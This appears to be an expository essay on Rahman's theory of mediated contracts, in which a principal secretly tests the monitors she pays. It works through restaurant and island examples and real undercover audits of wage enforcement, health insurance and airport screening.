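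Ann would need to check on Bob much less often if he had a steady job. Suppose she counts the till herself one night in ten and dismisses him without pay if she finds a mismatch that he missed. There is a mismatch one night in five, so if he skips the tally, she catches him one time in fifty. At $16 a night he earns a rent of $6, and if he expects the job to last 100 nights, he has $600 to lose. Skipping a tally saves him $10 but costs him $12 on average, so the flat wage that failed at the start now gives him enough reason to do the tally.

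Ann still has to count the till one night in ten, or hire Carol to do it and find a way to motivate her. In four out of five of these checks the till matches, so Ann learns nothing about Bob. Rahman proposes instead that Ann create some of the mismatches herself.

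## How can a principal pay for reports she cannot check?

If Ann takes money from the till herself, she knows that it is short without counting it. Rahman (*American Economic Review*, 2012) builds a contract on this fact. On nights she picks at random, Ann secretly removes cash before Bob does his tally. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports that the till matches. Bob has to count to find out whether she took any cash.

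Suppose at first that nobody else disturbs the till and Ann decides what to do by tossing a coin. She pays Bob $24 for the right report. If he tallies, he always earns the $24, which leaves him $14 after subtracting $10 for his effort. If he guesses, he is right half the time and averages $12, so he tallies. He also tells the truth, because a lie would cost him the $24.

Real mismatches complicate this. The till is short one night in five for reasons other than Ann, and if Bob reports such a mismatch on a night when she took nothing, he loses his pay even though his report is honest. An honest tally therefore earns the $24 on only nine nights in ten. After subtracting the trouble of tallying, Bob averages $11.60, which is again less than he would get by guessing. Ann would have to pay at least $25 for a right report, or $22.50 a night on average, but a tally is worth only $20 to her. In Rahman's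 story, only Ann causes mismatches, so this problem does not arise.

Ann can do better by asking Bob how much is missing. Suppose she takes money on one night in ten, a different odd sum each time, and pays Bob $150 only if his figure equals the sum she took. A guess will almost never be right. A real mismatch changes the total on a fifth of the test nights, so if Bob counts every night, he earns the bonus on 8% of nights. That is worth an average of $12 a night to him, which covers his $10 of trouble. When he finds $43 missing, he can't tell whether Ann or a waiter took it, so he reports it in the hope of being paid. Ann can still use his tally on test nights by subtracting what she took from his figure.

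### Robinson and Friday

Rahman works out the idea in full with an example in which Robinson monitors Friday's work. Effort costs each of them $1. Robinson then receives a signal, which only he sees, about whether Friday worked.

| | Friday works | Friday shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson monitors | Neither saves effort; the signal is good | Friday saves $1; the signal is bad |
| Robinson rests | Robinson saves $1; the signal is a coin toss | Both save $1; the signal is a coin toss |

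Monitoring itself produces nothing, so the principal would like Friday to work and Robinson to rest. But she needs Robinson to monitor some of the time to keep Friday working, and Friday must sometimes shirk so that Robinson has something to find.

She gives each man a secret instruction every day. With probability 0.9 she tells Friday to work, and otherwise she tells him to shirk. With probability 0.1 she tells Robinson to monitor, and otherwise she tells him to rest. She draws the two instructions independently, and neither man learns what she told the other. Once Robinson has reported, she pays them as follows:

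| Instructions | Robinson reports "good" | Robinson reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson to monitor, Friday to work | Robinson $1.11, Friday $10 | Nothing |
| Robinson to monitor, Friday to shirk | Nothing | Robinson $10, Friday nothing |
| Robinson to rest | Nothing | Nothing |

This is a *mediated contract*, in which payments depend on secret instructions the principal gave to other agents. The principal already knows what she told Friday to do, and she pays Robinson for working it out.

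If *μ* is the probability that she tells Friday to work and *σ* the probability that she tells Robinson to monitor, Robinson earns 1/*μ* for a correct good report and 1/(1 − *μ*) for a correct bad one. Friday earns 1/*σ* when he had orders to work and Robinson confirms that he did. To see whether the men will obey, compare everything that each could do, assuming that the other is obedient and honest:

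| Instruction | What he does | Effort saved | Average pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday: work | Works | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| | Shirks | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Friday: shirk | Shirks | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| | Works | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Robinson: monitor | Monitors, tells the truth | $0 | $2 | $2 |
| | Monitors, always reports "good" | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| | Monitors, always reports "bad" | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| | Monitors, reports the opposite | $0 | $0 | $0 |
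| | Rests, reports "good" | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| | Rests, reports "bad" | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| | Rests, repeats the coin toss | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Robinson: rest | Rests | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| | Monitors | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Friday's $10 is worth $1 to him on average, because there is one chance in ten that Robinson is watching. Robinson has nine chances in ten of earning $1.11 and one in ten of earning $10, so each of his payments is also worth $1 on average. He can earn only one of them if he guesses without looking, but he can earn whichever is due if he looks. Looking therefore raises his average earnings from $1 to $2, and the extra $1 exactly covers the cost of looking.

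Nobody gains by disobeying, but a man told to make an effort doesn't lose by it either. The principal can break these ties by paying a little more. If she raises every payment by a tenth, Friday gets $1.10 from working and $1 from shirking, while Robinson gets $2.20 from honest monitoring and at most $2.10 from anything else. Both men then still prefer to obey if Robinson misreads what he sees up to about 4.5% of the time, whereas with the original payments even a tiny error rate would make them prefer to rest.

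### What the tests cost

At the original payments, the principal pays out $1.10 a day on average. Friday gets 90 cents, which only makes up for his effort. Robinson gets 20 cents for monitoring that costs him 10, so he earns a small rent. He would earn the same if the news about Friday were public, because he would then need $2 for each day of monitoring too. The extra cost of private news is the work Friday doesn't do. If a day's work is worth $5 and costs Friday $1 of effort, each idle day wastes $4, which averages 40 cents a day over all days.

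Rahman suggests the principal may be able to avoid this waste by having Friday do something harmless instead of shirking, such as changing the colour of his socks. Ann's test is similarly harmless, since she can put the money back. But the harmless act must be as hard to observe as the work. If Robinson can see Friday's socks from his hammock, he can pass the test without checking whether Friday is working.

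The principal could also test less often, but she would then have to pay more for each bad report:

| How often Friday has orders to shirk | Pay for a correct good report | Pay for a correct bad report |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of days | $2.00 | $2 |
| 10% | $1.11 | $10 |
| 1% | $1.01 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1.001 | $1,000 |

Friday's pay rises in the same way when Robinson monitors less. With large enough payments, the principal can get as close as she likes to a workplace where Friday always works and Robinson always rests, but she can't reach it. Economists call this *virtual enforcement*. If she stopped testing Robinson altogether, no payment would be large enough, because he could always give the right answer without looking.

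Real payments have an upper limit. Suppose the principal can pay Robinson between $0 and $10, and he can either monitor honestly or rest and always report "good". He earns the same pay either way when Friday works. When Friday shirks, Robinson can earn at most $10 more by monitoring honestly. If *q* is the chance that Friday has orders to shirk on a day when Robinson has orders to monitor, monitoring adds at most 10*q* dollars to Robinson's average pay. It costs him $1, so *q* must be at least 0.1. If their instructions are independent, Friday must therefore shirk at least a tenth of the time, and slightly more for Robinson to strictly prefer monitoring.

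The principal can reduce this loss by linking the instructions, which Rahman's general model allows. A test is useless when Robinson is resting, so the principal should tell Friday to shirk only when she has told Robinson to monitor. For example, she could draw one of 91 cards each day. On 81 of them, Friday works and Robinson rests. On nine, Friday works and Robinson monitors, and on the last card Friday shirks and Robinson monitors. Friday shirks on one of the ten cards where Robinson monitors, and Robinson monitors on nine of the 90 cards where Friday works. Both men face the same one-in-ten chances as before, so the same payments will motivate them, but Friday now shirks on only about 1% of days.

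All of this requires the men to trust the principal. She could save $10 by denying that she ever told Friday to shirk, just as Ann could deny taking money from the till. Rahman assumes that the parties can verify the instructions afterwards. Ann could arrange this by writing down what she took, sealing the note in an envelope, and opening it once Bob has reported. Alternatively, Friday could decide at random whether to work and say afterwards what he did, and the principal could pay Robinson if his report matches Friday's. But Friday will choose at random only if he is indifferent between working and shirking, so the principal can't make him prefer working. Both versions also fail if Friday tells Robinson what to report, and bribery would make this more likely.

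### Covert tests in practice

Organisations were secretly testing their monitors long before Rahman described the contract. Retailers send mystery shoppers to their own stores. Businesses that pay people to check image quality through online services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk mix in images whose quality they already know. This is close to Bob's contract, because a worker who approves every image without looking will also approve the ones the business knows are bad.

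Police departments in Oakland and New York set up "integrity tests". In one, internal investigators dropped wallets containing marked money near randomly selected patrol officers to see whether they would hand in the full amount. Officers here are tempted to steal rather than to shirk, since seeing what is in a wallet they have found takes no further effort. Rare tests can still deter theft if an officer would lose enough by being dismissed, as with the inspector who has a well-paid job.

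The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, created a unit in 2005 that has run many undercover tests. *Department Of Labor* (Kutz and Meyer, 2009) describes a test of the federal division that enforces the minimum wage. Some investigators posed as workers with ten complaints, and others posed as their employers. The division handled one complaint properly, never recorded five, and recorded two as successfully resolved although the workers had reported that they hadn't received their money.

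One official told a supposed worker that the employer's revenue was too small for the law to apply, and claimed to have found the figure in a tax database. GAO had invented the employer, so it knew no tax records existed. An ordinary auditor might have accepted the explanation because it was plausible.

More recent tests have found similar weaknesses in the federal health insurance marketplace. According to GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), the marketplace approved subsidised cover for all four fictitious applicants in a 2024 test. In some cases it asked for documents, received none and provided the cover anyway. Of 20 fictitious applicants for 2025, 18 still had cover that September. GAO warns that the tests are too small to show how common fraud is among real applicants.

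The best-known airport results come from leaks, because the US government classifies the official figures. Zenko recounts in *How Not to Red Team* that government auditors carried weapons and fake explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts in 2015. In a new round of tests two years later, the failure rate was around 80%, according to an ABC News source cited in International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*.

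These figures don't measure how hard the screeners were trying. The inspector general whose office ran the 2015 tests blamed failures of technology and procedure as well as human error (DHS OIG, 2015). In Rahman's example, Robinson always sees the truth if he looks. Suppose instead that he notices only half of Friday's shirking even when he monitors carefully. The principal must then double the payment for a correct "bad" report to $20. She must also double the payment for a correct "good" report, to $2.22, or Robinson would do better by reporting "bad" every time without looking. Inspectors with poor equipment are therefore more expensive to motivate, and they will sometimes lose pay through no fault of their own.

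Airports also test screeners by projecting fake weapons onto X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the fake weapons on average.

European rules require screeners whose scores are too low to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. A screener could raise this score by flagging every bag, just as Bob could report a mismatch every night. Rahman's contract prevents this by also paying for correct reports that nothing is wrong. At an airport, the colleagues who search the flagged bags would soon notice the false alarms.

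High failure rates also don't show that testing is useless, because the screeners might do even worse if nobody tested them. But tests can motivate monitors only if the results have consequences. Zenko quotes the inspector general's complaint that years of audits of certain systems had "revealed no resulting improvement". In March 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* described a more extreme case. The Department of Homeland Security had restricted a key finding from its latest airport tests to 13 people, and the head of the agency that employs the screeners was not among them.

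### Can the monitor recognise a test?

Suppose Bob notices that Ann visits the restaurant before closing time only on nights when she takes money. He can then count the till only on those nights. He still passes every test and collects $12 a night on average, but his effort falls to $1 a night and Ann misses nine-tenths of the real mismatches.

The contract can fail even if Bob recognises only some of the tests. If he can spot half of them in advance, only one in nineteen of the remaining nights is a test. The $150 bonus is then worth about $6.30 to him on each of those nights, which is too little to make up for the trouble of counting. Ann would have to raise the bonus to about $240 to make him count every time.

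Something like this may have happened at American airports. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that the Transportation Security Administration, which runs most airport screening, hired a contractor to repeat its local staff's covert tests at 40 airports. The screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, so the earlier results had probably made them look better than they were. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. Zenko adds that testers may look like government employees or tip off screeners they know.

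The agency was still investigating the causes, so recognition may not explain the whole difference. Another weakness of the local tests was that the official in charge of screening at an airport also oversaw the tests there. Ann avoids this problem by taking the money herself. A principal who delegates the tests must also motivate the testers, who may prefer good results to accurate ones.

Recognizing a test does less damage if the monitor can do it only after looking. A screener must examine an X-ray image to tell that a weapon in it is fake. But *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) warns that screeners might look for signs of a fake instead of looking for weapons. The study had 51 screeners rate 600 test images, and their ratings imply that 34% of such images contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small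 purse. The figure was 65% when the system had projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray, but 8% for bags. Choosing images more carefully could therefore remove many of the clues.

A monitor who recognises a test after looking can also report the tests and keep quiet about real cases. If Ann always took $37, Bob could report every $37 shortfall and ignore the rest to protect a friend among the waiters. Ann should therefore vary the sum and choose amounts that a thief might take.

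Some misconduct is hard to fake convincingly. In the one complaint that the wage division handled properly, an investigator went to the employer's address, found no such business, and closed the case. GAO could test whether officials answered the phone, recorded complaints and followed them up, but not whether they would have inspected a real workplace carefully.

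## When does a contract that motivates the monitor exist?

Secret tests can motivate Bob, but some kinds of monitoring are hard to test. Rahman proves a general theorem that, roughly, a principal can get as close as she likes to the behaviour she wants if she can offer large enough payments and every departure from that behaviour would change the reports she receives under at least some instructions she could give the others.

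### The general model

A finite number of people each choose from a finite list of actions. Each person may then see a private signal, and everyone may also see a public one. The *monitoring technology* gives the probabilities of the signals for each combination of actions. On Robinson and Friday's island, for example, Robinson's signal is accurate if he monitors and a coin toss if he rests.

The principal first commits to a contract, which consists of a lottery over instructions and a pay scale. She draws a set of instructions from the lottery and gives each person his own in secret. Everyone acts, sees his signal and sends a report, which may be false. She then pays each person, and the amount can depend on everyone's instructions and reports. Roger Myerson described a similar arrangement in 1982, in which a mediator chooses the instructions and the pay together. *Mediated Contracts and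 Mechanism Design* (Strausz, 2010) shows that the two arrangements are equivalent if Rahman's payments may also depend on a random draw.

In symbols, let *a* be a list of actions, one for each person, with *aᵢ* for person *i* and *a₋ᵢ* for everyone else. Let *π(a)* be the probability that the principal draws *a* as her instructions, and *vᵢ(a)* what those actions are worth to person *i* before pay. *Pr(s | a)* is the probability of the signals *s*, and *wᵢ(a, s)* is person *i*'s pay. Suppose he has orders to do *aᵢ* but does *b* instead, and follows some rule *r* in deciding what to report. The contract is incentive-compatible if, for every person, every order and every choice of *b* and *r*,

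Σ *π(a)* [*vᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)* − *vᵢ(a)*] ≤ Σ *π(a)* *wᵢ(a, s)* [*Pr(s | a)* − *Pr(s | b, r, a₋ᵢ)*].

Both sums run over the instructions that the others might have, and the one on the right also runs over the possible reports. The left side is what he gains by disobeying, before pay, and the right side is the pay he loses on average. For example, when Robinson has orders to monitor, he gains $1 by resting. If he then reports "good", he loses $10 on the one day in ten when Friday has orders to shirk, so both sides come to $1.

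### What counts as detectable?

A *deviation* is any plan to disobey instructions, report dishonestly, or both. It is *detectable* if it changes the probabilities of the reports for at least one set of instructions to the others. Resting and always reporting "good" is detectable, because an honest Robinson would report "bad" when Friday is told to shirk.

Detection in this sense is statistical. If Robinson sometimes misread an honest signal, one wrong report wouldn't prove that he had rested. But he would make more wrong reports if he rested than if he monitored, and his pay can reflect that difference.

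Some deviations cannot be detected. Suppose Robinson has orders to rest, but he watches Friday anyway, ignores what he sees and reports the result of a coin toss. His reports then have the same probabilities as if he had rested, whatever Friday does. No contract could discourage him from doing this, but he has no wish to because watching costs him $1.

### One deviation at a time

Robinson can cheat in several ways, and a payment that deters one of them may encourage another. Suppose the principal pays him $10 for a correct "bad" report and nothing for a "good" one. He then gains nothing by resting and always reporting "good". But if he rests and always reports "bad", he earns as much as an honest monitor and saves $1 of effort. If the principal instead pays him $1.11 for a correct "good" report and nothing for a "bad" one, he gains by resting and always reporting "good".

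Rahman's *minimax lemma* shows that if the principal can deter each deviation with its own pay scale, then a single pay scale can deter them all, even if the separate pay scales conflict. Robinson's contract does this by combining the two payments.

The proof uses a game between the principal and an opponent. The principal chooses a pay scale, and the opponent chooses a deviation for one of the agents. The opponent's score is that agent's average gain from deviating, including any change in pay, and the principal loses the same amount. The opponent can always score zero by choosing obedience and honesty. A contract that works exists if the principal can choose a pay scale, before seeing the opponent's move, that prevents him from scoring above zero.

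The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, implies that the principal can do as well here by moving first as by moving second. If she moved second, she would need to deter only the deviation already chosen.

The principal can easily deter a single deviation if it is detectable, meaning that under some set of instructions it makes certain reports more likely and others less likely. She charges the agent for reports that the deviation makes more likely and rewards him for those it makes less likely, with a gap large enough that he loses more than he gains by deviating. An undetectable deviation doesn't change his average pay under any pay scale, so she can't deter it if he gains from it.

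The principal can therefore enforce a given lottery over instructions exactly when every profitable deviation is detectable under some instructions in that lottery. This condition also covers deviations in which the agent chooses at random among several ways of cheating, since such a mixture can be harder to deter than any one of them.

### Why pay must depend on instructions

Suppose the principal based Robinson's pay only on his reports, and not on what she had told Friday to do. If Friday works on nine days in ten, Robinson could rest and report "good" on a random nine days in ten, and his reports would look the same as honest ones on average. A better contract makes his pay depend on Friday's orders too. Rahman compares it to a game of hide and seek in which the seeker moves second. The principal doesn't really move second, but tying Robinson's pay to Friday's orders has the same effect.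 If Robinson plans to report "good" without looking, he will be caught when she has told Friday to shirk, and if he plans to report "bad", he will be caught when she has told Friday to work.

The advantage doesn't depend on private signals. One of Rahman's abstract examples can be told as a story about sampling. Bob must open one crate from each delivery, and everyone can see whether the fruit in it is sound. Choosing a crate fairly costs him $1 of effort. He can avoid that effort by taking a crate from the front, where the fruit is always sound, or from the back, where it is always rotten. Ann tosses a coin to decide which of two suppliers to use and doesn't tell Bob. Half of the first supplier's crates are sound, but only a third of the second's are.

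If Bob chooses fairly, he finds sound fruit five times in twelve on average. Suppose his pay depends only on whether the fruit is sound. Ann could stop him from always taking the front crate by paying more for rotten fruit, or from always taking the back one by paying more for sound fruit. But he could take the front crate five times in twelve and the back one otherwise. His average pay would then match an honest sampler's under any such pay scale, and he would save $1 on every delivery.

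Ann can solve the problem by paying $12 for sound fruit from the first supplier and $12 for rotten fruit from the second:

| How Bob chooses | Average pay, first supplier | Average pay, second supplier | Overall average | After his trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly | $6 | $8 | $7 | $6 |
| From the front | $12 | $0 | $6 | $6 |
| From the back | $0 | $12 | $6 | $6 |

Bob no longer gains by cheating, and if Ann raises the payments slightly, he strictly prefers to choose fairly. To match the results of honest choices with both suppliers, he would have to take the front crate half the time from one and a third of the time from the other, but he doesn't know which supplier he is dealing with.

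### How the regress ends

Ann would like the waiter to be honest and Bob to be free to spend his evenings at his desk. She can only come close to this, because the waiter won't stay honest unless Bob sometimes checks the till.

Rahman's main theorem concerns targets of this kind. A *disobedience* is a deviation in which someone sometimes does something other than what he was told to do, so lying alone doesn't count. The theorem states that a principal can virtually enforce a target, whatever the agents' preferences, if and only if every disobedience from the target is detectable. The behaviour that detects it can be rare and need not be part of the target. Surprisingly, the theorem places no condition on deviations from that detecting behaviour, even though those deviations are how the monitor himself could cheat.

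One half of the theorem is straightforward. If some disobedience is undetectable, someone might enjoy it, and then no payment could prevent it. Proving the other half requires dealing with the regress. Rahman's small example, adapted here to the restaurant, has two equivalent ways to monitor. Bob can count the notes by hand or by machine, and either method produces a total that Ann can verify. Ann sometimes tells him to count by hand, and he considers doing something else.

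Bob might stay at his desk instead of counting the till. This is detectable, because on nights when money is missing, only a count would reveal the shortage. Ann can make sure that money is sometimes missing, and pay Bob so that staying at his desk is unprofitable.

Or he might use the machine. If the two methods give the same results whatever the waiter does, Ann can't detect the switch. But then the machine also catches a thieving waiter as reliably as a hand count does, so she doesn't need to prevent the switch. If the machine could miss a theft that a hand count would reveal, the results would differ on nights with a theft, and Ann could detect the switch.

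Suppose Ann asks Bob to use the machine and he considers weighing the notes instead. Either weighing gives different results, and Ann can deter it, or it gives the same results and catches thieves equally well. The same reasoning applies to any further change of method. If Bob changes only when the new method suits him better, he never returns to one he has abandoned. Since he has a finite number of methods, he eventually reaches one with no undetectable alternative that he prefers. Ann can ask for that method from the start.

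The full proof must also allow for a monitor who switches among methods at random. Rahman handles this by having the principal mix the methods in proportions that the switching leaves unchanged. For instance, if Bob does a machine count whenever Ann asks for a hand count, and vice versa, Ann asks for each half the time. Bob still does each half the time, so he gains nothing on average by switching.

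This answers the question in Rahman's title without a second monitor. Ann deters Bob's detectable deviations with secret tests, and she can ignore his undetectable ones because they don't harm the monitoring. They could still harm her in other ways. For example, if the machine slowly damaged the notes and the count didn't show it, Bob's choice would cost her money, but he would still be an effective monitor.

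If a disobedience is detectable, Ann can deter it without knowing exactly how much Bob dislikes counting. As long as she knows an upper limit on what anyone could gain by disobeying, one pay scale can work for every set of preferences. She can also make obedience strictly better than disobedience, so that small mistakes about the monitoring technology or about what others will do don't destroy the incentives.

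A principal who already knows her agents' preferences doesn't need the theorem's full condition, as the island example shows. When Robinson is told to rest, he can watch Friday instead and hide it by tossing a coin. If he enjoyed watching, no payment could make him rest, so the principal can't enforce the target for every preference Robinson might have. The contract works in the example because Robinson prefers to rest.

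### When there is no cheapest way to monitor

The regress ends because Bob has a finite number of methods. If he could always find an equivalent method that took half as long as the last, Ann would have no final method to request.

A related problem arises when an agent who reports private information can tell arbitrarily small lies. *Detecting Profitable Deviations* (Rahman 2009) gives several examples in which every profitable lie is detectable but no contract makes the agent report honestly. In one of them, as the lie gets smaller, the agent's gain from it shrinks more slowly than the evidence against him.

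Suppose a waiter owes Ann between $0 and $1 and can keep the money by reporting that he owes nothing. Ann may later receive a clue, with probability equal to the square of his debt in dollars. If he owes 10 cents, the clue arrives 1% of the time, so to deter lying, he must lose at least $10 more when it arrives after a false report than when it arrives after an honest one. If he owes 1 cent, the clue arrives 0.01% of the time, and the difference must be at least $100. The required difference grows without limit as the debt approaches zero, so no finite fine is large enough for every debt.

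Ann could instead reward waiters who honestly report small debts when the clue arrives. But a waiter who owes $1 always produces the clue, so he would claim to owe whichever amount earned the largest reward.

If debts could take only a finite number of values, such as whole cents, Ann could set a fine large enough for the smallest debt. The contract would then exist, but she would be threatening a $100 fine to recover one cent.

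### The solitaire problem

It is tempting to simplify the main theorem for a principal who knows what her agents want. She might expect to need to detect only those disobediences that are profitable when everyone else follows the target. Rahman gives a counterexample in which Friday can play solitaire as well as work or shirk. Robinson now finds monitoring no more tiring than resting, and everyone sees the signal. This table shows what each action is worth to Friday before pay, along with the signal it produces:

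| | Friday works | Friday shirks | Friday plays solitaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson monitors | $0; good | $1; bad | $1; good |
| Robinson rests | $0; coin toss | $1; coin toss | $0; coin toss |

Solitaire is worth more to Friday when Robinson monitors, though Rahman doesn't explain why. The target is again for Friday to work while Robinson rests. Friday gains nothing from solitaire while Robinson rests, so every profitable disobedience involves some shirking, which Robinson can detect by monitoring.

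But Friday won't work unless Robinson sometimes monitors. If Robinson monitors one day in ten, solitaire is worth an average of 10 cents a day to Friday, while work is worth nothing. Both produce the same signals, so Friday is paid the same for either, and he plays solitaire. Monitoring less often makes solitaire less attractive, but Friday still prefers it to work as long as Robinson monitors at all, so the principal can't get him to work even occasionally.

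The outcome depends on the numbers. If solitaire cost Friday $1 when he had no audience, and Robinson monitored one day in ten, playing it would leave Friday 80 cents a day worse off on average. The principal could then virtually enforce the target even though she couldn't detect solitaire.

Rahman's exact condition for known preferences is that every profitable deviation is "uniformly and credibly detectable". *Uniformly* means that some finite limit on payments is large enough to deter all of them. Solitaire violates this condition because Friday can combine it with a little shirking. If he shirks on 1% of the days when he should work and plays solitaire on the rest, the principal needs payments beyond plus or minus $50. If he shirks on 0.1% of those days, the figure is $500, and it keeps rising as he shirks less.

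*Credibly* means that the principal can motivate the others to carry out the detecting behaviour. Suppose Robinson could watch from behind a hedge. Friday would have no audience, so solitaire would lose its appeal. But if hiding cost Robinson $1 more than watching openly and produced the same signals, he would watch openly whatever his orders were, and Friday would go on playing solitaire.

The example also shows that the monitor's undetectable deviations are not always harmless. Watching openly detects exactly as much as watching from behind the hedge, but it changes what Friday wants to do. The main theorem avoids this problem because it requires solitaire itself to be detectable.

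### When payments have a limit

Rahman also works out what a principal can achieve if every payment must lie between −*z* and +*z*. For each deviation, add up the changes it causes in the probabilities of all the reports, ignoring plus and minus signs, and average the total over the instructions in the contract. The principal can enforce the behaviour if and only if, for every deviation,

gain from deviating ≤ *z* × average change in report probabilities.

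Suppose *z* is $5 and Robinson could save $1 by resting and reporting "good". Friday has orders to shirk with probability *q*. On those days, Robinson's resting and reporting "good" lowers the probability of "bad" from 1 to 0 and raises that of "good" from 0 to 1, a total change of 2. The condition is therefore 1 ≤ 5 × 2*q*, so Friday must have orders to shirk at least one day in ten, the same minimum as with payments between $0 and $10.

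When payments have a fixed limit, virtual enforcement offers nothing extra, because the principal can exactly enforce any behaviour that she can approximate as closely as she likes. Raising the limit lets her enforce more behaviours.

Requiring that nobody's pay fall below zero doesn't affect whether a contract exists, since the principal can raise all the payments by the same amount. But she then has to pay that amount every time. Rahman asks only which contracts are possible, and a possible contract may not be worth its cost. Paying Bob simply to report whether the till matched, for example, cost Ann more than the tally was worth.

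Large payments cause further trouble if people dislike risk. Strausz illustrates this with two partners who share what they produce. A mediator usually tells both to work, but with a small probability *ε* he tells one of them to shirk. In that case the partner told to work receives 1/*ε* times the output, and the other pays the difference. If *ε* is 1%, each partner has one chance in 200 of receiving 100 times the output and one chance in 200 of paying 99 times the output. The partners come closer to efficient work as *ε* shrinks, but the gamble grows without limit. Strausz notes that it isn't clear whether such contracts can still approach efficiency when people dislike risk.

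Rahman suggests treating the payments as changes in what a person expects from a continuing relationship, such as a better chance of keeping his job, so they need not be in cash. The more patient he is, the larger these future rewards can be relative to what he gains by cheating today.

### Does almost every monitoring technology work?

Rahman also argues that detectability is common. If the people involved have enough different actions, every disobedience is detectable for almost all monitoring technologies. "Almost all" means that if someone chose the signal probabilities at random, the chance of an exception would be zero.

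The result depends on a count. Suppose only one person sees a signal. The condition for him is

(number of his actions) × (number of his possible signals − 1) ≤ (number of combinations of the others' actions) − 1.

A monitor who has two actions and sees only "good" or "bad" therefore needs colleagues with at least three combinations of actions between them. To go undetected, he would have to match the honest report probabilities for every combination. He has only a few choices to adjust, so with enough combinations he could match them all only by coincidence. A similar count limits the others' actions. If the monitor still sees only "good" or "bad" and has just one colleague, who sees no signal, that colleague may have at most one more action than the monitor.

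Robinson fails this test when Friday can only work or shirk. If Friday has a third action, both men pass, except in cases that have zero probability. Solitaire is one of these exceptions because it produces exactly the same signals as work, which makes it undetectable.

Such exceptions are less surprising in real jobs than when probabilities are drawn at random, because ordinary features of a job can produce them. A sleeping guard learns nothing, and a forged signature may look exactly like a real one to an inspector without a microscope.

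The count also doesn't show how large the payments must be. Suppose solitaire produced a "good" signal on 99% of the days when Robinson monitored, compared with 100% for work. Solitaire would be detectable, but to deter it the principal would have to offer Friday a bonus of at least $100 for a good signal, since he gains $1 from solitaire and it reduces his chance of the bonus by only one percentage point. If Robinson monitored one day in ten, Friday would earn an average of $10 a day for giving up a chance to shirk that is worth $1 to him.

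### Commitment, secrecy and trust in the instructions

Before anyone acts, the principal must commit to the contract, including the instructions that reduce her output and the large payments she will rarely have to make. She must keep each person's instructions secret from the others at least until the reports are in. She must also be able to prove afterwards what the instructions were, as Ann could with her sealed note. Strausz suggests giving each person his instruction on a piece of paper, which he would have to produce once the results were known. But Friday could also show his paper to Robinson beforehand, which matters if the two men collude.

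These requirements restrict who can be the principal. Robinson can't be the principal because he would know the answers to his own tests. Friday can't either if he has to pay Robinson, because he could record an instruction to work and then secretly shirk. Robinson would honestly report "bad", the report wouldn't match the instruction, and Friday would owe him nothing.

A principal with no money at stake would have less reason to lie. Rahman describes such an arrangement with a second worker, Saturday. The principal usually tells both workers to work, but sometimes picks one at random to shirk. If Robinson's report matches the instructions, he pays each worker who had orders to work. If he is wrong about one worker, he pays a penalty to the other. If he is wrong about both, he pays each a very large penalty. The payments among Robinson and the two workers always add up to zero, so the principal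 neither gains nor loses by telling the truth about her instructions. Giving them also takes her no effort, and Rahman concludes that nobody needs to monitor her. The conclusion assumes that she tells the truth when she has nothing to gain by lying, and that nobody bribes her.

Keeping all the money within the group makes detection harder. *Mediated Partnerships* (Rahman and Obara, 2010) shows that the evidence must then also identify someone as innocent, such as the mover who could not have caused a bad result alone.

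### When everyone ignores the instructions

Even a contract that meets all these conditions can fail if people expect one another to disobey. Rahman acknowledges that his contracts always also have "babbling" equilibria, in which everyone ignores the instructions because everyone else does.

On the island, suppose Friday shirks every day whatever his orders are. Robinson's pay depends on discovering those orders, but he can no longer learn anything about them by watching Friday. So he rests and always reports "good". Since the report is always the same, Friday gains nothing by working. The principal still pays both men whenever she has told Robinson to monitor and Friday to work. At the original payments, this costs her $1 a day on average, almost as much as the $1.10 she would pay if both did their jobs.

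Raising the payments by a tenth doesn't help, because shirking and resting are still strictly better for each man when the other ignores his orders. Rahman sees one advantage in these equilibria, which is that people can also ignore private messages from one another, so Robinson might disregard a hint from Friday about his orders. But a principal can't count on the men to ignore each other's messages and follow hers. Ichihashi and colleagues instead look for contracts that leave only the good outcome, starting with a signal that the principal sees herself.

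## Can monitors be checked against each other?

Rahman's principal checks a monitor's report against instructions she herself gave. She could instead hire a second monitor and pay both when their reports agree. Ann couldn't motivate Bob with pay that depended only on his own report. Azrieli (2022) finds in *Delegated expertise* that a decision maker in Ann's position can still get useful information by hiring several experts and basing their pay on all their reports.

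Suppose Ann buys oysters from beds along a shore. On any given day, a bed is as likely to be polluted as clean. Bob tests one bed and Carol tests the next. Pollution spreads in patches, so the two beds are in the same condition on 80% of days. Each test costs the tester $3 in time and trouble.

Ann pays Bob and Carol $12 each if their reports agree and nothing if they differ. If Carol tests her bed and tells the truth, Bob can agree with her 80% of the time by doing the same, which leaves him an average of $6.60 after the $3 cost of testing. If he makes up a report, he agrees with her half the time and averages $6, so he prefers to test. He also prefers to tell the truth, because the opposite report would match Carol's only 20% of the time. Carol has the same incentives. The bonus has to be more than $10 because testing costs $3 and raises the chance of agreement by 30 percentage points.

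### From auctions to costly information

The idea comes from research on auctions. Crémer and McLean showed in 1988 that a seller can capture the whole gain from an auction when the bidders' private information is correlated. Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, explains that even a very weak correlation is enough if the parties are indifferent to risk and payments in either direction can be as large as necessary.

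Ann could use the same method if she could fine her monitors. She would pay them $5 for agreement and fine them $5 for disagreement. An honest tester would average $3, which just covers the cost of the test, and a guesser would average nothing. If the two beds matched on only 51% of days, the payment and the fine would each have to be $150. Glover doubts that contracts this sensitive to the exact correlation can explain much of what people do.

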